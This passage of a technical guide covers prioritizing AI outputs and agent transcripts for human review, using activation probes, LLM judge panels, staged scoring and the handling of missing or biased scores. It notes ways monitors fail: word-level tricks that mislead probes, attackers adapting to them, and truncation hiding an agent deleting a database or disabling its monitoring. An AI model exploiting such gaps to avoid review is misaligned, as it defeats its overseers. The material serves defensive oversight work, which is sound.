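Across all errors, the probe's lead over self-assessment was 3.4 to 11.6 percentage points for Qwen and 7.6 to 16.6 for Gemma (95% intervals). The paper reports no intervals for the confident errors. With Llama, the probe found no more errors overall than the combined score, because Llama's output already showed much of its uncertainty. On a second financial dataset, TAT-QA, the probe's lead over self-assessment was between 0 and 7 points, with margins of error of about 12 points, so the probe may have had no advantage.

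The probes also lost 0.07 to 0.16 in area under the curve when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, although both datasets ask for numbers from financial reports. In these tests, they usually did worse than the output-based scores. A team would therefore need graded answers for each new task. Another probe, which used the activations from just before the model began its answer, caught 30% to 38% of the confident errors. These probes probably respond in part to how hard a question is, rather than to whether a particular answer is wrong.

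Probes can also flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to do this, which needed about a millionth of the computation of the language models it matched. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. In the worked example, the probe's rates would give about 1,040 flagged transcripts, of which 43 would deserve review. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have partly learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes.

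Single words could mislead this probe. It classified a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Putting a harmful request after an innocent one, such as a request to plan a trip to Barcelona, could lower the score.

Long texts are also harder to score. If ten tokens score 1 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.1 in a message of 100 tokens but only 0.00015 in a transcript of 65,000. Using the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless word that scores high. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes based on maximum scores worked better on long texts than probes that averaged scores. Training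 directly on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

The Google DeepMind work tested probes on the prompts people send, not on the model's outputs, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to customers who use a model over the internet.

### Judges with a rubric

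A judge reads the output itself, so it can detect a reversed negation or a missing clause. In Metzger's study of Pali translations, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labeled every translation as valid, a minor error or a major error, and the panel used the majority label. On the 500 translations that Metzger also labeled, the panel found 185 of his 190 errors, or 97.4%. It also flagged 102 of the 310 translations he considered valid, mostly as minor errors, where the line between an error and a different choice of words is partly a matter of opinion.

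The panel had a published human translation to compare with, which a newly translated text wouldn't have. To rank translations for review, Metzger therefore had the same three models score each one from 0 to 100 using only the Pali and the English. The 500 translations contained 91 errors he considered major, so reviewing 50 translations could find at most 55% of them. The 50 ranked riskiest contained 47.3%. Because of that limit, the result is better than it looks beside the 81.6% reported at the same 10% budget when other model judgments served as the labels.

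A budget of 20% allows a fairer comparison because it is large enough to cover every major error in each set. At that budget, the shares were 73.6% with Metzger's labels and 94.7% with the panel's. The scores seem to match other models' opinions better than a human's, although Metzger had also chosen the 500 to include many difficult cases. He was the only person who labeled them, so the study doesn't show how much a second Pali reader would have agreed with him.

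A 10% review budget caught 81.6% of the major errors with stronger judges, but 61.4% with judges about as capable as the translators. A team reviewing the strongest model available can't get a stronger judge, and any judge may be biased or fail to return a score.

Metzger estimates that a 20% review budget would catch 48.7% of major errors if translations were ranked only by the rarity of their source passages. But combining rarity with the strong judges' scores at equal weight made the judges' ranking worse, lowering the area under the curve from 0.970 to 0.926. Once a good judge has read a translation, the rarity of its source passage adds little information about whether the translation is wrong.

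Judges don't always beat simpler methods. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared ways of ranking bank alerts about possible money laundering. The alerts are records of transactions, not model outputs. The first number column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, and the other two describe the alerts that each method would pass to an investigator.

| Method | Area under the curve | Precision | Recall |
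|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Decision trees trained on labeled alerts | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Neural network using links between accounts | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| The same, with added consistency checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

On its own, the language model received a summary of the alert and some of the transactions, while the two classical models had been trained on labeled examples. It caught up with them only when it also received bank policies, customer details and similar past cases. Without this extra material, 38% of the evidence items cited in its explanations didn't exist, compared with 4% when it was included. Reviewers who rely on a judge's explanation to save time should check that the cited passages exist.

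This is fairly weak evidence about language models in general. Torres and colleagues used synthetic data and don't name the model. They also give no margins of error, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.71 may be due to chance. Bank alerts are also mostly amounts, dates and account links, which suit classical models better than transcript text does. Still, a team that already has a few hundred utility labels should compare its judge with an ordinary classifier trained on simple features.

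### Scoring in stages

The most expensive score doesn't have to cover every output. A team can compute a cheap score for all of them and pass only some on to the next stage. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the average cost per output as

$$C = c_1 + \beta_1 c_2 + \beta_1\beta_2 c_3 + \dots$$

Here c₁ is the compute needed for the first score, β₁ is the share of outputs that goes on to the second stage, and so on. The total never exceeds the compute needed to calculate every score for every output.

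Suppose each of the 100,000 transcripts in the worked example has 65,000 tokens, and scoring has three stages. The first stage uses rules and a probe, which cost $0.0001 per transcript. The second uses a small judge at $0.10 per million tokens, or $0.0065 per transcript. The third uses a panel of three strong judges at $2 per million tokens each, or $0.39 per transcript for the panel. Each of the first two stages passes on the top 10% of the transcripts it receives, and every stage keeps 90% of the deserving ones.

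| Stage | Transcripts scored | Cost | Deserving transcripts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and probe | 100,000 | $10 | 90 |
| Small judge | 10,000 | $65 | 81 |
| Panel of strong judges | 1,000 | $390 | 73 in the top 200 |
| Total | | $465 | |

Running all three on every transcript would cost $39,660. With these invented prices and catch rates, the last stage accounts for 84% of the cost of the staged approach, although it scores only 1% of the transcripts.

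A strict first stage also causes reviewers to miss some deserving transcripts. If the first stage sent 30% of the transcripts to the next stage, and these included 97 of the 100 deserving ones, the total scoring cost would rise to $1,375 and the reviewers would find about six more deserving transcripts. The extra $910 is small compared with the cost of the 600 hours of expert time that the 200 reviews take.

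The example assumes that each stage loses a different 10% of the deserving transcripts. If all three stages would lose the same ten, the other 90 reach the reviewers. Such overlap helps when stages run in sequence, but it reduces the number of cases caught when a team flags everything that at least one detector flags. Two detectors that catch 60% and 50% of the cases catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% together if their misses are independent, but only 60% if the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Different kinds of score are therefore most useful side by side, while a filter that runs before a judge should above all lose very little that the judge would have caught.

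Staged systems also differ in which outputs they send on. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system clears prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. One combination outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

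McKenzie and colleagues instead send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model judge, then average the two scores. With one of their language models, sending 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending all of them. This rule suits their test data because half the conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. When only one transcript in 1,000 deserves attention, the median transcript is almost certainly harmless and the difficult cases are near the top, so a team should send the highest-scoring transcripts to the judge.

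Metzger proposes a workflow that starts with rarity and disagreement among translations and ends with strong judges, but he didn't test it as a whole. The first stage seems too weak for a strict cutoff. The top 20% by his best mix of rarity and disagreement contained an estimated 60.6% of the major errors, so even perfect judges reading only that 20% would miss about four in ten major errors.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures the cost of such a system on computer security events, not model outputs. In a two-day test, simple detectors produced 4,732 signals a day from 422,509 events. The system merged these signals into 85 alerts for a language model, which kept 22 or 26 depending on the model. Another 21 rare and severe signals a day went straight to the analysts, who saw 42 to 47 alerts in all, two or three of them false. The model calls cost $0.07 a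 day with a light model and $0.76 with Gemini 4. At the same price per call, sending every event to the model would have cost roughly $340 or $3,800 a day.

The direct route for severe signals is worth copying. If a team knows of a pattern it must not miss, such as an agent trying to disable its own monitoring, a rule can put every match on the review list regardless of the judge's score. The rule catches only patterns the team has thought of, so an unfamiliar kind of failure still has to pass every stage to reach a reviewer.

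## Missing and unreliable scores

A transcript can also drop out because one of the stages returns no score for it. Its place in the ranking then depends on a software default that the team may not have chosen. The Python library pandas, for example, puts missing values last by default in both ascending and descending sorts. If the list is long and there is little review time, nobody will read the transcripts at the end.

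### How scores go missing

A judge model may refuse to give a score. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same evaluation tasks. When the task was to pick the more relevant of two medical passages, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 refused none. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, the judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The evaluation software averaged the other four scores, and the original report did not show that two were missing.

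Scores also go missing because of ordinary technical failures. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a comparison of small decision models with language model judges, one model lost 22 of 243 items to a rate limit, the provider's cap on how many calls a customer may send. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of prepaid credit, so one judge stopped after 44 of 260 items.

Sometimes the judge replies, but the program can't extract a score. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), all 612 calls to a local judge returned replies, but the program rejected 211 of them because the judge had wrapped its answer in code formatting marks. The share of unreadable replies was 61% with one version of the grading criterion and 8% with another. A reply can also have the right format but contain nothing. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) counts these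 empty replies separately, because a format check alone would accept them.

Failure rates vary widely, so a team has to measure its own. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), they stayed below 3% for each of seven judges. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) used seven other judges to grade Korean counseling conversations. Six of them failed on at most 0.6% of judgments in any part of the study, but Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 1.3% to 34.2%, nearly always because it reached the output length limit. Its failure rate was highest when the prompt asked for only a verdict, and was 2.4% on the same kind of cases when the prompt also asked for a sentence of reasoning. Opus's internal reasoning can't be turned off and may have used up the output limit.

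Long transcripts can also lead to missing or unreliable scores. Some services reject a text that is too long, as one did with 72 of the 243 items in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, while other programs cut it to fit. The judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) receives only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens). It still returns a score, so the gap is easy to miss, even if the agent deleted a database in the part that was cut. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when the input had to be shortened. For texts that did fit, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length depended on the task.

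Anomaly scores can be missing because most detectors need a value for every feature. If the log of tool calls is lost, the share of failed calls is unknown, and a standard detector can't score the transcript.

### Three reasons with different consequences

Statisticians distinguish three cases based on what the chance of a missing score depends on. Let M mean that the score is missing, X be everything the team can observe about the transcript, and Y be whether the transcript deserves attention.

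| Case | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | P(M given X, Y) = P(M) | A brief outage hits calls at random |
| Reasons visible in the data | P(M given X, Y) = P(M given X) | The judge fails more often on long transcripts, whatever they contain |
| The very thing reviewers are looking for | P(M given X, Y) depends on Y | The judge refuses because the agent wrote working attack code |

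In the first case, unscored transcripts deserve attention as often as scored ones. In the second, that holds only among similar transcripts. For example, if long transcripts are more often dangerous and more often unscored, the unscored group contains a higher share of dangerous transcripts than average, but the team can estimate that share from scored transcripts of the same length. In the third case, scored transcripts are a poor basis for this estimate, because the transcripts most like the unscored ones are also unscored.

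Statisticians call the second case "missing at random", though it isn't random in the everyday sense. The boundary between the second and third cases depends on what a team records. In the Portuguese study, the judge's refusals depended on the question, not the answer, so a team that had stored the questions could have predicted them. Without the questions, the refusals would look unpredictable, and they would fall on the subjects where a bad answer does the most harm.

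Technical failures aren't always random. An agent stuck in a destructive loop produces a long transcript, which makes the judge more likely to time out. Someone has to read a few of the unscored transcripts to find out whether the failures were random, because the available scores come only from the other transcripts.

### Where unscored transcripts belong

Suppose experts can review 200 of 10,000 transcripts. Of the 10,000, 20 deserve attention and 500 have no score, and 10 of the 20 are among those 500. Of the other 10, 7 rank in the top 100 and 8 in the top 200.

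If the team ranks the unscored transcripts last, it reads the top 200 scored transcripts and finds 8. If it ranks them first, it reads 200 of the 500 unscored transcripts in random order and finds 200 × 10/500 = 4 on average. If it reads the top 100 scored transcripts and 100 random unscored ones, it finds 7 in the first group and an average of 100 × 10/500 = 2 in the second, for a total of 9.

Now suppose that only 1 of the 20 is unscored. Chance alone would produce this on average, since the 500 unscored transcripts are 5% of the total. If the ranking is as good as before, 70% of the other 19 are in the top 100 and 80% are in the top 200.

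| Policy | Found if 10 of the 20 are unscored | Found if 1 of the 20 is unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored last | 8 | 15.2 |
| Unscored first | 4 | 0.4 |
| 100 reviews for each group | 9 | 13.5 |

With the same assumptions about the ranking, the equal split beats ranking them last once at least 7 of the 20 are unscored.

The best split follows from comparing one review with another. Let S(k) be the expected number of deserving transcripts among the k highest-scoring ones, and let q be the share of unscored transcripts that deserve attention. A team that reads k scored transcripts and spends the rest of its 200 reviews on unscored ones finds

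$$T(k) = S(k) + (200-k)\,q .$$

Moving one review from the unscored to the scored group changes the total by

$$T(k+1)-T(k) = \bigl[S(k+1)-S(k)\bigr] - q .$$

The move helps as long as the next scored transcript is more likely than q to deserve attention. The team should therefore work down the ranking until that probability falls to q, then spend the remaining reviews on the unscored transcripts.

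When 10 of the 20 cases are unscored, q is 0.02. The first hundred scored transcripts yield 0.07 cases per review and the second hundred only 0.01, so the team should switch to unscored transcripts before the end of the list. The equal split may not be the best one. If all 7 cases in the top 100 were in the top 60, the team could switch after 60 reviews and expect to find 7 + 140 × 0.02 = 9.8 cases. When only 1 of the 20 is unscored, q is 0.002 and even the second hundred yields 0.019 per review, so the team has no reason to switch.

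This assumes that the yield falls steadily down the ranking. If harmless oddities fill the top 50 places, the next review looks worthless at the start, and a team following the rule would give up on the scores too early.

The rule helps more when the team knows why each score is missing. Suppose 100 of the 500 unscored transcripts are refusals and contain 8 of the 10 cases, while the other 400 are technical failures and contain 2. The team would then find an average of 0.08 cases per refusal reviewed and 0.005 per technical failure. If it reads all the refusals and the top 100 scored transcripts, it finds 8 + 7 = 15 cases, compared with 9 if it treats the 500 as one group.

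Reviewers can tell why a score is missing only if the software stores the reason. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from unreadable replies and note that providers mark refusals in different ways. Software that recognized only one provider's mark would report no refusals for the others.

A team doesn't know q in advance but can estimate it by reading a random sample of each unscored group. The section on reviewer error and missed cases covers this sampling.

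### Four ways to supply a score

Rescoring does little unless the cause of the failure has gone away. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, one request failed because of a temporary provider error and succeeded when resubmitted. But when the prompt asked for only a verdict, Opus 5.5 failed on 432 first attempts, and the published counts imply that only 38 of these succeeded on a second attempt.

It is better to change whatever caused the failure. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had parse failures because some judges' explanations ran past 4,000 tokens, when a few hundred are typical. Forcing the replies into a fixed structure nearly eliminated these failures. The 211 replies in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* would probably have been readable without the formatting marks. That paper kept to reading rules set in advance, which is right for measuring a judge, but a review team can strip the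 marks.

When a judge refuses to score a transcript, a team can try another judge. The second judge may score higher or lower than the first, though. If it scores a point higher, every transcript it scores would rank too high on the review list. The team can measure the difference by having both judges score the same hundred transcripts.

A lenient rule for extracting scores from replies can do more harm than a missing score. The program in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) accepts the first whole number from 1 to 100 in a reply, even if the reply contains other text. If a monitoring system did the same, it would read a reply that began "In 3 places, the agent..." as a score of 3.

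**Imputation** replaces each missing score with an estimate. Using the average score, the simplest estimate, would put the 500 transcripts somewhere in the middle of the 10,000, so none would be among the 200 reviewed. A model that predicts the score from length, subject and tool use could do better if scores are missing for visible reasons. It fails in the third case because it is trained only on transcripts that the judge didn't refuse to score.

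Missing features allow more choices. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, compared five on simulated data and standard anomaly benchmarks, well before anyone had transcripts of this kind:

- Mean imputation fills in the feature's average.
- MAP imputation fills in the most probable value, given the other features.
- Reduction uses only detectors that don't need the missing feature.
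- Marginalization computes the density of the remaining features alone.
- Proportional distribution is for detectors built from trees. Where a tree splits on the missing feature, the case being scored goes down both branches, and its score combines the results, with each branch weighted by its share of the training data.

"Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values" recommends proportional distribution for isolation forests, MAP imputation for Loda and marginalization for ensembles of Gaussian mixture models. Mean imputation was among the weaker options in the paper's analysis and most of its experiments. If an agent's tool log were lost, mean imputation would fill in average values and make the agent's tool use look ordinary.

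Imputation can also reuse an old value. When a request keeps failing, *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* carries the model's previous estimate forward. A monitor that rescores an agent after every step could do the same, but if the previous score was low, the step that made the judge refuse would also get a low score.

A **fallback score** is a constant that a program uses when the real score is missing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the program counts an unreadable reply as a failed run with a confidence of zero. It also asks the judge twice and counts a split verdict, which occurred in about 2% of runs, as a pass. If reviewers read failed runs first, they would see the unreadable replies early and the split verdicts late, although the judge gave no clear answer in either case.

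If unscored transcripts get a fallback score of 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, all 500 rank first and reviewers find 4 cases in the example. With a fallback of 1, they find 8. The best constant fallback is the score at which scored transcripts deserve attention as often as unscored ones do, which is 2% of the time here. This places the unscored transcripts at the point where reviewers should switch under the equal-yield rule.

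An interval keeps the uncertainty visible. Suppose the ranking uses the average score from three judges, the third judge failed, and the cutoff is an average of 5.

| Scores from the two working judges | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 6.0 | 9.0 | On the list in any case |
| 5 and 6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Undecided |
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | 4.3 | Off the list in any case |

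Only the transcript in the middle row needs another call. But if all three judges fail, the interval covers the whole scale and can't help set priority, so the team has to use the group's yield instead. Bellibatlu and colleagues also compute bounds for their judges that refuse, counting every refusal in the least favorable way. Those bounds are wide where refusals are common.

### Noise, ties and drift

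Even when a score is present, it may be unreliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each judge the same prompt twice, nearly always at temperature zero, the setting that should make replies most repeatable. The two verdicts agreed between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge and task, and at least 99% of the time in a third of the judge-task combinations.

Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused further disagreement. For summaries rated from 1 to 5, agreement dropped by another 18 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 6 points on tasks with two possible answers. Merging the five ratings into two removed about 59% of that extra disagreement, because most changes were a single point, which a coarser scale usually hides.

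Repeatability also depends on the surrounding software. Repeated ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 99.8% of the time when the researchers called the model directly, but only 68.4% of the time when they used an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. A team should therefore measure repeatability in the system it will use.

Random scoring errors do the most damage when few transcripts deserve attention. If errors lifted just 2% of the 9,500 scored transcripts to the top, those transcripts would take 190 of the 200 places. Scoring the top few hundred again and averaging each transcript's scores before any expert reads them is an inexpensive protection. Transcripts that ranked high by chance will usually drop, but this won't recover deserving ones that errors kept out of the top few hundred.

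A judge that scores transcripts in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will produce many ties. Suppose a team can review 200 transcripts, and 50 score 9 or 10 while 600 score 8. After reading the first 50, the team can read only 150 of the 600, and the scores give no basis for choosing among them. If the 50 contain 6 of the 10 scored cases and the 600 contain the other 4, a random draw of 150 finds 1 of those 4 on average, and finds none about three times in ten.

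A fixed order, such as oldest first, matches a random draw on average only if age is unrelated to danger. It also gives the newest of the 600 no chance of review in any week. A random draw gives each of them a known 25% chance, which helps the team later estimate what it missed. Better still, a second score can break the tie. Averaging two judges' scores, for example, allows half points, and averaging three allows thirds.

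**Drift.** A provider can update a model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that such an update could shift every number in their study at once, and that they had no second host to help them detect it. They store the version name that the provider reports with each call, but this reveals an update only when the reported version changes. Scoring the same set of transcripts every week would reveal other changes too.

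If an update on Wednesday raises every score by a point, the week's list will be mostly transcripts from Thursday and Friday. Ranking each half of the week separately avoids this, as long as both halves contain about the same number of cases.

Replacing a judge can cause a much larger break. For one of its tests, *RefusalBench* (2026) had to assemble a panel from the judges available at the time. One judge labeled 58.1% of the outputs as containing no response, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two. When the researchers checked those outputs, they found long technical answers. The judge had failed, but its failure appeared as an ordinary label about the model under test.

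### Judges that score too high or too low

A biased judge causes different problems depending on whether the team uses a threshold or a fixed number of reviews. For example, an accurate judge might give 200 of the 9,500 scored transcripts a score of at least 7.

| Judge | Reviews with a threshold of 7 | Found with the threshold | Found in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 200 | 8 | 8 |
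| One point too high on everything | 900 | 9 | 8 |
| One point too low on everything | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| Three points too low on internal test work | 140 | 5 | 5 |

If a score threshold determines which outputs people review, a judge that scores every output one point too high more than quadruples the workload. A top-200 list stays the same because the extra point doesn't change the order.

In the last row, 3 of the 8 cases happened during internal test work, and the judge excuses them. The threshold team sees its alerts fall from 200 to 140 and may ask why. The top-200 team still reads 200 transcripts, because 60 others move up to fill the empty places, so its workload looks normal and nobody notices the three missed cases.

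Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measures both kinds of error for 16 models acting as judges. Apollo, an AI safety company, took real coding sessions and had a model insert failures, such as exposed passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions. Each judge scored the resulting 2,904 transcripts from 1 to 10 using a written rubric. Apollo compared these scores with reference scores from a longer process, in which several models reviewed each transcript and were told which failure it contained.

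It reports the rank correlation with the reference scores, which matters for finding the worst 50 transcripts, and the average distance from those scores, which matters for using a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the smallest average distance, at 0.90 points. Among the judges, Claude models often identified a violation and then discounted it because the work was internal or the action was only planned, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score violations as if they were production emergencies.

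Two of Apollo's examples show why adding or subtracting a constant isn't always enough. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process and made changes that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that anyone is allowed to see.

| Judge | Production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
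| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the last three | 6.0 | 3.7 |

Neither Sonnet 4.6, which looks lenient, nor GPT-5.5, which looks severe, separates the serious case from the trivial one in this pair. Shifting either judge's scores up or down would not put the two cases in the right order. Averaging the scores of the last three judges does separate them.

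Across all the transcripts, that trio reached a rank correlation of 0.92. Asking the same model again helped much less, because repetition cancels noise but not bias. Models from the same company also tended to make the same errors, so all the best combinations mixed companies. Apollo chose and tested these combinations on the same data, so the gain on new transcripts is probably smaller.

Even judges from different companies aren't independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine judges from seven model families provide about as much independent information as two. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six judges could tell whether an agent had called the right tools in the right order. On hard requests, when the judges had no correct answer to compare with, all six had 77% to 82% agreement with a rule-based grader, regardless of their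 size.

Apollo reports that averaging scores from two inexpensive models often beats a single run of an expensive one. At Apollo's listed prices, two such models together cost $0.044 per transcript, or $440 for 10,000, compared with $4,200 for Opus 4.8 alone.

Apollo acknowledges that these results are seriously limited because models produced the reference scores, so a judge does well by agreeing with other models. Apollo's staff agreed with the reference in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but people can accept a score they are shown even if they would have chosen a different one. The set is also full of inserted failures, and only 45 transcripts have a reference score of 10, so a high correlation on it doesn't show how well a judge would find 20 transcripts among 10,000.

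### Rubrics that leave the verdict open

Judges may also disagree because the rubric has no rule for weighing one criterion against another. In Apollo's production example, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both identified the violation, but Opus 4.8 gave credit because the damage was recoverable, while GPT-5.5 gave most weight to the lack of permission.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for judges that choose the better of two responses. Suppose someone asks how to get to campus. Response A gives two options and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and is brief. If the two criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two that B meets have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A rubric that lists the four criteria without weights therefore doesn't determine a winner.

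Pan and colleagues express this as an interval. Let x be the list of differences between responses A and B, with 1 where A is better, −1 where B is better and 0 where they are equal. They compute w·x for every set of weights w that the rubric allows. A wins if all the results are positive, and B wins if all are negative. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

The researchers then tested whether judges recognize cases that the criteria leave undecided. They gave six openly available models, with reasoning switched off, the criterion results directly and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. All six handled the clear cases perfectly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. When a choice stayed the same after the researchers swapped the two responses, it always followed the majority of the criteria, which the instructions had expressly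 forbidden.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a related test, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. But it can't supply weights that the rubric leaves out. When the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol was given actual responses and no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments on conflicting criteria. In 119 of those 176, it didn't mention how it had weighed the criteria. With an explicit rule for conflicts, it never named a winner.

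A severity score has the same problem, since a 6 could mean grave but reversible harm or slight but permanent harm. A team can ask the judge to score each criterion separately, then apply its own weights. If the team isn't sure about the weights, the cases whose severity depends on them are good candidates for human review.

Pan and colleagues tested that idea on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. The test did not use a language model as a judge. A simple rule with equal weights produced 26,710 verdicts, 487 of which named the opposite winner from the person's. They then allowed each weight to vary between 0.2 and 0.4, which left 2,222 verdicts (8.32%) open, and used that number as the main review budget.

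| What reviewers read first | Errors caught with a 1% budget | 8.32% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 1.0% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Smallest margin under equal weights | 3.2% | 26.7% | 64.1% |
| Open verdicts | 6.5% | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| Conflicting criteria, smallest margin first | 6.5% | 54.0% | 74.2% |
| Highest risk according to a trained model | 13.1% | 53.8% | 76.3% |

At the main budget, reviewing the open verdicts caught more than half of the errors, matching the results of a model trained on 18,674 earlier verdicts with known results. It also caught twice as many errors as reviewing the verdicts with the smallest margins, because a margin of 0.25 can arise in two ways. One response may be better on one criterion and equal on the rest, in which case the verdict is the same under any allowed weights. Or it may be better on two criteria and worse on a third, in which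 case a weight of 0.4 on the third cancels its lead.

Reviewing the open verdicts first works less well at other budgets because they are all tied. With 267 reviews, the team has to pick at random from the 2,222 open verdicts, and the trained model catches twice as many errors because it can rank verdicts within that group. With 5,342 reviews, the team runs out of open verdicts and has to fill the rest of the list at random, unless a second score ranks the remaining verdicts.

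The trained model was also better when the researchers counted a verdict as wrong if the person had called the comparison a tie. It then caught 32.5% of the errors at the main budget, compared with 23.7% for the open verdicts. All these figures count errors that would reach a reviewer. Pan and colleagues didn't test how many a reviewer would correct, or how long that would take.

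## Ranking by the value and cost of a review

Some errors take a reviewer a minute to correct, while others take hours or have no clear correction. Suppose one answer is 90% likely to exaggerate how widely a finding applies, but a reviewer couldn't tell for certain from its source. Another is 60% likely to contain a wrong number, and the right number is in the table it cites. A list sorted by probability of error puts the first answer on top, but a reviewer would probably do more good by checking the number in the second.

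In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues propose a score that takes this into account:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

Here r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, which can come from any of the risk scores described earlier. The ease of correction, c, runs from 0 to 1. The impact, h, is the harm the error does if nobody corrects it, and q is the amount of resources the review uses, such as minutes of a reviewer's time.

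The product r × c × h is an expected utility, meaning the average harm that a review would prevent, only if three conditions hold. The risk has to be calibrated, so that 30% of the answers with a risk of 0.3 really are wrong. The values of c and h have to be quantities, not just ranks, so an error with an impact of 2 must do twice the harm of an error with an impact of 1. The harms also have to be additive, so the benefit of correcting one answer can't depend on which others people correct. This last condition fails when 40 answers share a fault with a single cause, because the first review may lead to a fix for all 40, and the other reviews would then prevent no further harm. Park and colleagues don't claim that systems in use meet these conditions.

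### Reviews of different lengths

Dividing by q gives the harm prevented per minute. Sorting outputs by that quotient can work badly when time is limited, even though it seems like the obvious method. Suppose a reviewer has 10 minutes and three outputs to choose from.

| Output | Risk | Ease of correction | Impact | Value | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
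| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.90 | 4 | 2.70 | 10 | 0.27 |

A reviewer who ranks the outputs by value per minute reads B and then A. The remaining eight minutes aren't enough for C, so the total value is 1.26. Reading only C would take the full ten minutes and yield 2.70.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, in which you choose the set of items with the greatest total value whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the items are reviews and the weights are the minutes they take. Sorting by value per minute is a shortcut that gives the best list if all reviews take equally long or if half a review yields half the value.

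In other cases, the share of the best possible total that the shortcut loses is smaller than the share of the budget that the longest review takes. If the reviewer could fill the last eight minutes with 80% of C, the total would be 3.42, and no list of whole reviews can beat that. The shortcut therefore loses at most the value of that partial review, which is worth no more per minute than the reviews already chosen.

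In the example, C takes up the whole budget, so the guarantee is worthless. In the worked example at the start, a three-hour review is 0.5% of the 600-hour budget, so the shortcut achieves at least 99.5% of the best total. If the same team planned one eight-hour day at a time, a single review would take 37.5% of the budget, and the shortcut could fall far short of the best total. Planning by the week or month is therefore better.

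A team with short review periods can compare the reviews chosen from the sorted list with the single most valuable review that fits, and take whichever is worth more. That picks C here and always achieves at least half the best total. A program can also find the exact answer by calculating the best total for every number of minutes, adding one output at a time. For 36,000 minutes and 10,000 outputs, this takes 360 million simple steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The estimates of risk, ease and impact are likely to cause much more error than the shortcut. So is the estimate of reading time, since nobody knows how long a review will take before starting it.

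### A test on 720 answers

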